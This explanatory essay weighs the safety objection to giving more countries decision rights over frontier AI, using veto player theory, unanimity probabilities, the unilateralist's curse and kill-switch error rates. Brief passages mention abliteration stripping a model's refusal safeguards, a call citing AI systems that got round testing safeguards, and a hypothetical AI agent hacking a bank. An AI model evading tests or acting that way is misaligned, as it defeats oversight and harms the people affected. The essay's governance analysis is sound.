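# Safety objections to widening decision rights over frontier AI

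## Who decides about frontier AI, and what is the safety objection to sharing those decisions?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and those two governments have more power over the companies than any other government, but the results affect people everywhere. AI governance, the effort to steer the technology through law, institutions and agreements, includes a long-running dispute over whether the rest of the world should share in the decisions. Some opponents concede that the present arrangement is unfair but argue that sharing the decisions would make frontier AI more dangerous. They think the countries left out should receive money, technology or access to AI instead of a role in the decisions.

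An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Part of the dispute arises because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it without asking the developer. They can also strip out its safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which removes its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Many frontier developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which they can monitor and withdraw. Others publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them.

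### What it can mean to have a say

A government that wants a say over a company's release of a new frontier model could be asking for different things. Consultation would let the government give an opinion, which the company may ignore. A right to information would let it see test results or accident reports. A vote would count towards the outcome, though a majority could override it. A power to block is stronger, because the release could not go ahead until the government agreed. Political scientists call the holder of such a power a veto player.

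A halt right lets its holder stop something already under way, such as a training run or a running service, without the agreement of the others. It is easy to confuse with a right to block decisions, which can have the opposite effect on a model that is already running. If a shutdown needs everyone's agreement, any one party can keep the model on.

A decision right is a recognised power to propose, approve, block or halt a decision about building, releasing or using AI. Consultation and information are useful but are not decision rights, because a country can learn a great deal about a model and still have no means of stopping it. Exclusion means being affected by decisions about frontier AI without having any decision right over them.

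Shareholders have a claim on profits and can usually vote on who sits on the board, but they don't vote on whether to release a given model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic, a leading developer, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A country that bought a small stake in such a company would share in the gains but have almost no influence over the risks.

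### Who decides in late 2026

Developers make most of the decisions that matter. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, lists them: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. States also have considerable power, and Chesterman stresses their hold over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. But a government has to choose to use this power, and one without frontier companies, chip factories or a very large market has little of it.

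The US government has used its powers unevenly. Its order of June 2026 cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Claude models, but it has relied on promises for safety inside the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Basu reports that the accord fits on one page and sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including reviews by evaluators from outside the company and independent supervision by its board. President Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary, and Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. So evaluators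 get information and boards supervise, but no outsider gets an enforceable power to block a release. The accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

China regulates AI services at home, with measures on content labelling and safety assessment (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*). It also wants to help write the global rules. In June 2026 its top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited all countries to join (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). According to The Express Tribune's *The race to rule AI*, the attraction for countries not aligned with the United States is access to technology, help with building capacity and a say in governance, without having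 to choose sides.

Stan reported that the G7, a group of seven wealthy industrial democracies, ended its June summit with talks about giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. That would let the partners use the models without giving them a say in decisions about them. The G7 countries were already the best represented in AI governance. Chesterman notes that when the UN looked at the seven most important international initiatives in 2024, only the G7 members belonged to all of them, and a hundred states belonged to none.

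Middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with some economic or technical weight in AI, have mostly issued joint texts. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), opens by citing AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards.

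Nine governments and nine companies followed on 9 November with a declaration in Paris. The signatories listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, xAI, or the American or Chinese government. The developers that signed promise mechanisms to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training, which leaves the power to halt with the developers themselves. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

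The United Nations has the widest membership but almost no power to compel countries to act on AI. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives advice. In November 2026 it told countries that they could adapt openly available models or build narrower systems, since frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The UN also held a summit on AI safety with Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November, where Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

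*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. These speeches show that governments want to discuss AI, but they amount to consultation at most.

### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Those who hold the decisions can share either benefits or power with others. Benefit sharing gives others money, access or resources derived from AI, such as a grant, a new medicine or monitored use of a model over the internet, without much changing who holds power. Power sharing gives them decision rights or capabilities that do change the balance, such as a veto over the development or release of a model, model weights or offensive military technology. In the safety objection, compensation means benefit sharing in place of decision rights.

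Giving a government a seat can mean sharing benefits or sharing power. A government that joins a working group on ethics, or sends scientists to help with safety research, may gain information and some goodwill. If its seat gives it the power to approve, block or stop things, the host is sharing power, even if it presents the seat as another benefit. The same test applies to a seat in China's proposed organisation.

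The line is unclear in other places too. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a large enough transfer that can't be revoked would make the recipient a stronger rival. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. A pool that lets a country run existing models would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, but one big enough to train a frontier model would shift it.

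### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the safety objection runs as follows.

1. Each additional party whose agreement is necessary slows a decision down, and some decisions about frontier AI cannot wait.
2. Wider participation brings wider access to models, methods or weights, and wider access brings more leaks and thefts.
3. A body with broad membership will include authoritarian governments, and a share in the decisions would add to their power.
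4. Benefits can make up for the lack of a vote.
5. Therefore decision rights should stay with the few who hold them, and those few should compensate everyone else.

The objection that sharing decisions causes delay applies to vetoes but has little force against consultation. The objection that it causes leaks depends on what participants can see or copy, which could be a lot or almost nothing. The worry about authoritarian governments is about who the members are, so it would remain even if the body worked fast and kept its secrets. Without premise 4, which is easy to overlook, the argument shows that sharing decisions has dangers but leaves open whether those excluded have any reason to accept their exclusion.

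The safety objection combines arguments from different people, some of whom would probably reject its conclusion. Chesterman observes that regulators who act too slowly expose their citizens to risk, and that major change in global institutions has usually needed a catastrophe first, such as the First World War for the League of Nations and the Second for the United Nations. Action on climate change is hard even with a fairly clear scientific consensus, and AI moves faster and has no consensus at all. Chesterman uses this to explain why global rules lag, and doesn't argue for shutting countries out. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* Chesterman is reviewing, comes a little closer to that argument. On Chesterman's reading, Maas's account requires some tolerance for small, like-minded groups that settle norms first, even though this makes the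 system more fragmented.

The leakage premise rests on the fact that every new place that holds a model's weights, or has privileged access to them, is another place to steal them from. A recipient may also use what it learns for military purposes, or break the agreement under which it got help and then speed up a dangerous project of its own. Even some people who favour sharing benefits cite these risks as a reason to prefer monitored and revocable access. The G7's phrase "trusted partners" similarly implies that some countries may have access and others may not.

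Amodei, the best-known advocate of the premise about authoritarian governments, argued in a September 2026 essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds that claim "more asserted than demonstrated", but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. The broader view, that American dominance is essential if AI is to go well for the world, is common enough that AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* treats it as the usual justification for the race. These arguments are about who should lead in technology. They support premise 3 only if one also assumes that votes in an international body would help an authoritarian government to catch up or to hold others back.

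Some proposals would compensate other countries for their cooperation. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* sketches a coalition of states, probably under American leadership, whose members regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. The coalition shares the benefits of AI to make up for the burdens of regulation. In a more openly strategic version, the United States would use benefits to protect its lead, so that it could slow down for safety work. It might offer rivals defensive technology if they stop their riskiest projects and leave American model weights alone, and offer allies protection and money in return for help with chips and export controls. Neither version requires the leader to give other countries a vote on what it builds.

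### The case for sharing the decisions

Defenders of wider decision rights start with the people AI affects. Vashistha (2026), a computer scientist at Cornell University, contends in the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the world outside the United States and China has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Vashistha argues that the billions of people there deserve a say in what AI is for and whose needs it serves, according to Newsroom America's summary, *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Schools, hospitals and government offices everywhere are adopting AI, while a few places set its safety standards and decide which values frontier models reflect and which languages they support.

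The essay supports this with figures on concentration. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide from 2022 to June 2026 went to the United States, 10% to China and 18% to all other countries together. A Carnegie Endowment study of over 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, found that three quarters worked for employers in the United States or China. These figures measure capacity, and the essay infers control from them, which is natural given how much Chesterman finds that the companies decide for themselves. If the inference holds, a grant to an excluded country would not change who chooses the standards, values and languages.

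UN Secretary-General Guterres makes a related argument in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He says power is moving from states and governing institutions "to a small number of companies and persons", and insists that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. Of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

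An interviewer at Bridgetown asked Mia Mottley, Barbados's prime minister, whether a frontier lab should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both, and wanted the cut-off to be "a condition of the sale". This would be a limited halt right, because Barbados could stop a model's use only on its own territory.

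Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh directly oppose the objection on safety grounds. Their report comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and its contributors include Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies, alongside academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil. Its call for a "community with a shared future for humankind" is Chinese diplomatic language, so the report is partly a statement of Beijing's preferred order, but its safety argument does not depend on that preference. The report argues that harm from AI crosses borders because data, algorithms and models do. No country can stay unaffected, and no single country or region can constrain the technology with its own rules. Safety therefore needs a framework based on broad consensus, and the report wants the United Nations at its centre.

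They add that the danger is growing, citing a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, although increased reporting also raises such a count. They do not accept that inclusion has to slow decisions, and they list authority and efficiency among their proposed system's aims. Their view on withholding technology is nearly the opposite of the objection's. They argue that export controls and technological blockades have not effectively stopped AI from spreading, and that the zero-sum thinking behind these measures leaves countries less able and less willing to take part in safety work.

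## Do more veto players slow the response to an AI crisis?

The safety objection assumes that each additional party whose agreement is necessary slows decisions. Its theoretical support comes mainly from political science. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared presidencies, parliaments and coalition governments by their veto players, and argued that policy becomes harder to change as these players grow in number and as their positions move apart. This theory is about which changes are possible, not how long people take to agree on them.

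### How an added veto changes what is possible

In veto player theory, the status quo is whatever continues if nobody agrees on a change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) assumes that each veto player has an ideal policy and accepts any change that moves policy closer to it. The changes that all of them accept make up the "winset". Adding a veto player adds a condition that any change must meet, so the winset can only shrink or stay the same.

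Suppose a widely used AI model starts to misbehave, and several governments must agree on how tightly to restrict it, on a scale from 0 (the status quo of no restrictions) to 10 (a complete shutdown). One government would like a 4 and another an 8. The first prefers anything between 0 and 8 to doing nothing, because every point in that range is nearer to 4 than 0 is. The second would accept anything above 0, so together they can agree on any restriction below 8. Giving a veto to a third government that would like a 6 changes nothing, because it accepts everything the other two accept. Adding ten more governments that would like something between 4 and 8 would make no difference either. But a government that would like a 1 rejects everything from 2 upwards, so giving it a veto cuts the range from eight points to two. A government that would like a 0 would veto every restriction.

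The same holds when governments disagree about several things at once, such as how tight the restrictions should be and how long they should last. The status quo and a proposed change can be drawn as two points on a map, with a boundary halfway between them. Everyone who prefers the change has an ideal point on the same side of the boundary as the change. If that is true of all the existing veto players, it is also true of any newcomer whose ideal point lies among theirs. Tsebelis says the existing players "absorb" such a newcomer. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to what a body can do, because a single new member that profits from the status quo can block everything, while five who think like the old members make little difference.

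The voting rule also matters. In a parliament of five equal parties where any three can pass a law, no single party is a veto player, because a majority can form without it. Tsebelis treats that parliament as one collective veto player. If three of the parties form a fixed coalition, each gains a veto and the winset shrinks. By the same logic, a body of 15 governments is one veto player if it decides by majority and 15 if it needs unanimity.

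For Tsebelis, whether people want policy to be easy to change depends on whether they like the status quo, so he doesn't regard a small winset as a fault. For example, a veto over the release of a dangerous model protects a status quo worth keeping.

### Unanimity and membership

Unanimity quickly becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose that each party approves an emergency measure with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve is 0.95 to the power of the number of parties, which is 77% for 5 parties, 46% for 15, and about 1 in 20,000 for the 193 members of the United Nations. If only a simple majority of the 15 must approve, the measure fails less than once in five million attempts.

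To estimate the delay, suppose that each party takes one day on average to reply and that the times follow an exponential distribution, so a party that has not yet answered is as likely to answer in the next hour as it was at the start. With 15 parties, the first reply arrives after an average of 1/15 of a day. The next takes another 1/14 of a day, because 14 parties remain, and so on down to the last, which takes a full day. All 15 replies therefore take about 3.3 days on average (1/15 + 1/14 + … + 1/2 + 1), while the eighth, which completes a majority, arrives after about 0.7 days.

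| Parties | Chance that all approve | Average wait for the last reply | Average wait for replies from a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 2.3 days | 0.8 days |
| 15 | 46% | 3.3 days | 0.7 days |
| 193 | 0.005% | 5.8 days | 0.7 days |

The last column hardly changes as membership grows. More than half of 193 governments would reply about as quickly as more than half of 15, so in this model nearly all the delay from a larger membership comes from a unanimity rule, which requires waiting for every government.

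Real governments don't decide independently, though. Allies consult each other and often rely on the same intelligence, so they tend to approve or refuse together. If 15 governments always decided alike, they would all approve 95% of the time, the same as a single government. The independence assumption therefore exaggerates how much adding friendly members reduces the chance of unanimous approval. But giving every party the same 95% chance of approving understates the effect of adding a member that opposes the measure from the start. The model also leaves out bargaining. A government that knows the others are waiting for its signature can ask for something in return, and the others can amend a failed proposal and try again, which turns some refusals into delays.

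### How international bodies have performed

Most of the evidence on real organisations concerns ordinary legislation. Tsebelis's example is the European Union, where each government in practice held a veto until a treaty that took effect in 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, which lets a large weighted majority pass a law. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

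Golub's 1999 paper *In the Shadow of the Vote* tested this familiar story on 1,262 proposals for European directives from 1974 to 1995 and found little support for it. Decisions became slower after 1987, partly because the same reform gave the European Parliament a second reading of many proposals. That procedure lengthened the time to adoption by 147% compared with only asking for the Parliament's opinion, and a later one that let the Parliament reject a proposal outright lengthened it by 174%. Most of the extra time came with the additional stages, before the Parliament had a veto. A body that wanted to avoid delay would have to limit formal rounds of review as well as vetoes.

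The voting rule did make a difference. From 1974 to 1979, proposals that could pass by majority took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity. After that the advantage fell to 13%, which Golub blames largely on Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and fought the other governments over the budget. Golub also suspects that in the 1990s governments habitually sought consensus even where the treaty allowed a majority vote, which informally restored their vetoes.

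Adding Greece in 1981 and Spain and Portugal in 1986 had no detectable effect on the speed of decisions under either rule. Golub tentatively suggests that this was because countries had to accept existing European law before they could join, which in Tsebelis's terms would make them easy to absorb. A global body on AI that admitted both the United States and China would have no such requirement, so the finding is less reassuring about how quickly that body would act.

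Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, studied 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. Organisations with more majority voting increased their output of decisions in the long run, while the number of members had no significant effect. However, growth in output is only loosely related to how quickly an organisation responds in an emergency. The study also compares each organisation mainly with itself over time, so it can't show whether a body of seven members would act faster than one of 193. Unanimity is still common. Sommerer and colleagues cite a count of 266 organisations in 2004, of which 35% decided by unanimity or consensus.

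The political scientist Heidi Hardt timed 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009, from the request for help to the start of the operation. The African Union took 3.8 months on average and the much richer European Union took 6, according to The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014). Hardt, who interviewed 50 ambassadors, credits the African Union's speed to informal talks and personal ties. The reviewer objects that Hardt did not control for the kind of operation, and a few civilian advisers are presumably easier to approve than a large force. Even 3.8 months would be far too slow for most emergencies involving software.

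The UN Security Council is the best-known example of how a hostile veto can block action. A resolution needs nine votes from its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If each member independently approved with probability 0.95, the Council would pass a resolution 77% of the time, and the ten elected members would barely affect that figure. But the permanent members often disagree strongly. In February 2022 the Council voted on a resolution about Russia's invasion of Ukraine only one day after the invasion began, but Russia vetoed it.

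### How fast an AI crisis would move, and whose consent a response needs

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, lists possible AI crises that would probably unfold at very different speeds. AI failures that freeze financial markets or bring down a power grid could do much of their damage within hours. A pathogen engineered with the help of AI would take longer to spread, perhaps weeks.

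The paper's fastest kind of crisis has a useful precedent in WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment) that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. By that evening, an independent security researcher had stopped it by buying a domain name. Some British hospital trusts had already shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. WannaCry exploited a known flaw and had a simple fix, but an attack run by a capable AI system might have neither weakness.

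Even so, fifteen governments that each took a day on average to reply would need about 17 hours to produce the eight answers that make a majority, and by then an attack like WannaCry could have done most of its harm. A majority vote would therefore come too late, unanimity would take even longer, and a meeting of five close allies might also be too slow. In a crisis that lasts hours, somebody has to act on authority they already have. The number of veto players matters in practice in slower crises, where there is time for a decision but not for months of negotiation.

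Many of the obvious responses need no foreign consent. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. A government can give orders to companies on its territory, as the United States did in June 2026, when its order cut off foreign access to Claude the same day. A country that merely uses a model can block it at home, the power Mia Mottley wanted for Barbados. Giving other countries seats in an international body slows none of these steps unless its rules forbid members to act alone. A treaty that required the United States to obtain twenty signatures before shutting down an American model would be dangerous, but countries can have a vote on common standards or the release of new models without such a clause.

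Other responses do depend on foreign governments. If a dangerous model is running in a data centre abroad, or if people in many countries have downloaded its weights, the developer's home state can't stop it by giving orders at home. A worldwide pause in training would need the agreement of every country able to train such models. But consent is needed in these cases because states control their own territory. Leaving China out of an international body would remove its vote there but wouldn't make its data centres any easier to reach. The delay premise applies only to decision rights that require someone's agreement where it wasn't already needed, and there are fewer of these than the objection implies.

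Acting quickly can also do harm. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers could bring down systems that depend on them, including banking, healthcare and food distribution. A mistaken emergency shutdown could have similar effects, many of them in countries that had no part in ordering it.

### When a crisis weakens vetoes

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that ordinary vetoes would survive a serious crisis. They argue that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible today, but that crisis conditions "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". In 2008, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to bypass the usual obstacles. They rescued banks and injected money into frozen credit markets, and lasting reforms to financial regulation followed.

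This is consistent with veto player theory, because a disaster changes what governments want and can make the status quo worse for all of them. In the earlier example, the government that wanted a 1 on the scale of restrictions might want a 6 once the model had damaged its own banks. The others would then absorb it, and the range of possible agreements would return to its full width even though the number of vetoes had not changed.

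There are reasons to rely on this cautiously. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and officials broadly understood how it spread. An AI crisis might hurt one country while its rival gained ground, or leave governments arguing over whether AI was to blame, and in either case the vetoes would probably hold. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale and add that the opportunity a crisis creates soon passes. Much of their evidence also concerns the rules governments adopt after a crisis, so it is little help for the first few days.

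If vetoes are respected, they can weaken a decision as well as delay it. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce AI agreements to the lowest common denominator, since the text has to satisfy the least willing member. For global rules, weak terms may be a more serious drawback of unanimity than delay, because what the rules contain matters more than a few weeks.

But the paper also poses a problem for the safety objection. According to the paper, concentrated authority allows fast decisions if others recognise it as legitimate, but responses "fragment or stall" if they contest it. Developing countries had little influence over the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, although it had damaged their economies. Governments with no say over frontier AI would have a reason to contest an emergency decision by Washington and a few companies. If the response depended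 on their cooperation, that could delay it more than a vote would.

### Delay without a veto

Defenders of wider decision rights can also reply that small groups can cause long delays on their own. One example is the World Health Organization's handling of Ebola in West Africa. Its Director-General can declare an international health emergency on the advice of a committee, and no member state has a veto. WHO (2015) dates the first report on the outbreak in Guinea to 23 March 2014. The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days later, after about 1,000 people with the disease had died, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*.

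On 4 June, WHO staff raised the possibility of declaring an Ebola emergency. CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* describes internal messages obtained by the Associated Press, including a 10 June memo warning that the affected countries could see a declaration, or even a meeting of the committee, as a "hostile act". CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* adds that officials worried about the countries' economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca. A WHO spokeswoman denied that politics had played a role and said people had misread the documents.

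The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts who reviewed the response, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration and said that the early months had lacked "independent and courageous decision-making". Fidler (2015), in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, thought the panel had been too lenient with the Director-General. The Director-General could have convened the committee well before August without declaring anything. The committee had met nine times about MERS, another viral disease, by July 2015 without a declaration. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, argues instead that the WHO was slow because it had come to think of Ebola as a neglected tropical disease and no longer as a global threat.

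*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) uses this outbreak to test a method of timing crisis responses that separates recognising a crisis from deciding on measures and carrying them out. By Honigsbaum's account, much of the failure was a failure to recognise the crisis, which has little to do with voting rules. If the memos do explain the delay, the affected governments had something close to an informal veto, because officials were afraid of offending them. Keeping decisions about frontier AI in few hands wouldn't necessarily free the decision-makers from such pressure, and commercial interests might add to it.

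Only the Director-General could convene the committee, so one person's hesitation could delay a meeting. Giving any one of several parties the right to convene it might have helped, because the most alarmed party could have acted without waiting for the others. In the waiting-time model, the first of 15 parties acts after 1/15 of a day on average, or about an hour and a half, and each further party with the power to raise the alarm shortens the wait. Adding parties also makes false alarms more likely, but an unnecessary meeting does far less harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

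## Which decisions become safer when more parties must agree?

When each party has a veto, failure to agree leaves the default outcome in place. If several governments can each stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, the weights stay private unless all of them agree to the release. If the same governments must all consent to shutting down a harmful model, a single refusal keeps it running. The premise that vetoes cause dangerous delay therefore holds for shutdowns but not for publication, where the veto is meant to delay a dangerous step.

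### Why the most optimistic party decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several well-meaning parties can take a risky step alone. Suppose a few developers have similar models and each could publish its weights. All of them want what is best for the world, but each estimates the effects separately and makes some error. The developer with the most optimistic estimate publishes, even if all the others decide against it.

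Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each of n developers wrongly concludes the opposite with probability p. If their errors are independent, all n hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, that chance is 41% for 5 developers, 65% for 10 and 88% for 20.

In the original model, p depends on how bad the step is. Each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, each party has about a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one, and with four parties the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all four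 kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm.

The curse also works in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic party then decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. The table extends their model to five parties deciding on two steps, one harmful and one equally helpful, such as a well-judged rescue.

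| Rule for five parties | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a helpful step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | 99.99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring unanimity almost always prevents the harmful step but also blocks more than half of the rescues. A majority vote does well at both preventing the harmful step and allowing rescues.

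A single decision-maker would also remove the curse, which is an argument for keeping decisions in few hands. Bostrom and colleagues show that even a rule letting the tallest member of the group decide would remove the bias towards action. But the group would then be exposed to that one member's errors, and in this example would take the harmful step 16% of the time. Frontier AI also has no single decision-maker at present. Several companies can each release a model without asking the others, which corresponds to the "any one can act" row of the table.

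*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models such a release in more detail. It compares publishing a new AI model, which gives it to attackers and defenders at once, with a restricted pre-release that gives it to defenders first. Across several generations of models, the restricted pre-release was the better choice in 80% to 95% of random draws of the uncertain quantities. It was most often the better choice for the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which had the largest increase in offensive capability. The calculation is about one lab's decision. If a rival published an equally capable model during the waiting period, attackers would catch up and much of the benefit would disappear.

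A party that knows about the curse can help counter it by demanding more evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 standard deviations with two parties to 1 with four. A race may undo this benefit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. If a developer believes it is safer than its rival, then the worse the catastrophe it fears, the more reason it has to get there first. Asking such a developer to take the danger more seriously would make it go faster, but a binding vote could still restrain it.

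### Who should vote, and whether the curse is real

The simplest remedy in the original paper is a majority vote among those able to take the step. For frontier AI, that would mean a vote among a few developers or their governments, excluding most of the world. Bostrom and colleagues raise two doubts about limiting the vote in this way. First, millions of people may have to live with the result. Second, some parties lack the ability to act only because they decided earlier that the project was a bad idea, so leaving them out biases the vote towards enthusiasts. In frontier AI, those enthusiasts would obviously include companies that have spent billions on their models.

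They also see a reason to limit who votes. If five nations can each carry out a project and one intends to go ahead however the vote turns out, the other four could fairly deny it a vote. This supports excluding a government that would not accept losing the vote, but not excluding the many governments that have no frontier project.

Critics of the theory think it discourages useful dissent. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that a society that is too deferential for other reasons might benefit from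 some unilateral action. The objection is strongest for whistleblowing and weakest for irreversible steps, such as publishing model weights.

### Different majorities for going further and pulling back

A voting rule can make it harder to move in one direction than in the other. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, worked out such a rule for geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The method is so cheap that one medium-sized country could do it alone. Without a rule, the country that wants the most cooling would set the level for everyone.

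Suppose each unit of cooling beyond what a voter wants harms that voter by λ, and each unit short of it harms them by 1 − λ. If the level rises slightly, the share s of voters who wanted more each gain 1 − λ per unit, and the rest each lose λ. The increase is worth making if s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ, which simplifies to s > λ. If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, λ is 3/4. An increase should then need three quarters of the votes, and a decrease only one quarter.

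Weitzman chose the factor of three somewhat arbitrarily and openly calls the proposal naive. The proof also assumes that all voters weigh the two errors equally, which the United States and its rivals would certainly not do over AI. The reasoning still applies to AI, however. Training a more capable model or releasing it more widely would need a large majority, while a minority could order a pause. If hospitals depend on a model, stopping it could be the worse mistake, and the same formula would then make it harder to stop.

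### The error rates of a halt right

Halt rights need a working off switch. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee said that the world does not yet have the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits on AI development, and should build it so that the option exists (openparliament.ca). *Taking control* (2023) called for a multinational AGI consortium that would do safety research and maintain emergency infrastructure, including a kill switch. Several governments could instead share access to the switch, with a set number required to use it together.

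Suppose nine holders each have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any year. If any one of them can order a stop, the formula for the curse gives 1 − 0.99^9, so a false stop occurs in 8.6% of years, or about once every 12 years. If two must agree, the figure falls to 0.3%. The next table shows the rates of false stops and missed dangers, assuming each holder recognises a real danger with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

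| Holders who must agree | Years with a false stop | Chance that they stop a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 8.6% | 99.998% |
| 2 of 9 | 0.3% | 99.96% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.008% | 99.6% |
| 5 of 9 | under 0.0001% | 90% |
| 6 of 9 | under 0.0001% | 73% |
| 9 of 9 | under 0.0001% | 4% |

A government that held the only switch would have a false-stop rate of 1% and would miss 30% of real dangers. Nine governments, any two of which can order a halt, do better on both counts. This counts heavily against the view that sharing decisions must make emergencies more dangerous, at least where the shared power is a right to halt with a low threshold. The view is right in the case in the bottom row, where all nine must agree on a shutdown. They almost never do, even before counting the days lost waiting for replies. A single international consortium would face the same choice in its voting rules, since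 a board of nine that decides by majority corresponds to the row for five.

Moving from two holders to one would catch slightly more dangers and cause many more false stops. With one real danger every ten years, a missed danger would have to be roughly 2,000 times as bad as a false stop for the change to be worthwhile. Some people fear AI catastrophes that would be far worse than that. But these tiny differences in detection come from the assumption of independence, the weakest part of the calculation.

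### Shared errors and misuse

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warns in its guidance that a fault shared by digital safety systems can trigger a safety function when nothing is wrong. Similarly, nine governments that read the same mistaken intelligence report could raise nine false alarms at once. If half of each holder's 1% false-alarm rate came from such a shared source, false stops under the two-holder rule would rise from 0.3% of years to about 0.6%. Requiring all nine holders to agree would still leave them at 0.5%.

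Shared blind spots are worse because adding holders doesn't fix them. If every holder misses the same one danger in five because they all rely on the same test results, the chance of a stop cannot exceed 80%, no matter how many holders there are or how few must agree. A tenth government could add a lot by running its own tests, but adds little if it only reads the developer's report.

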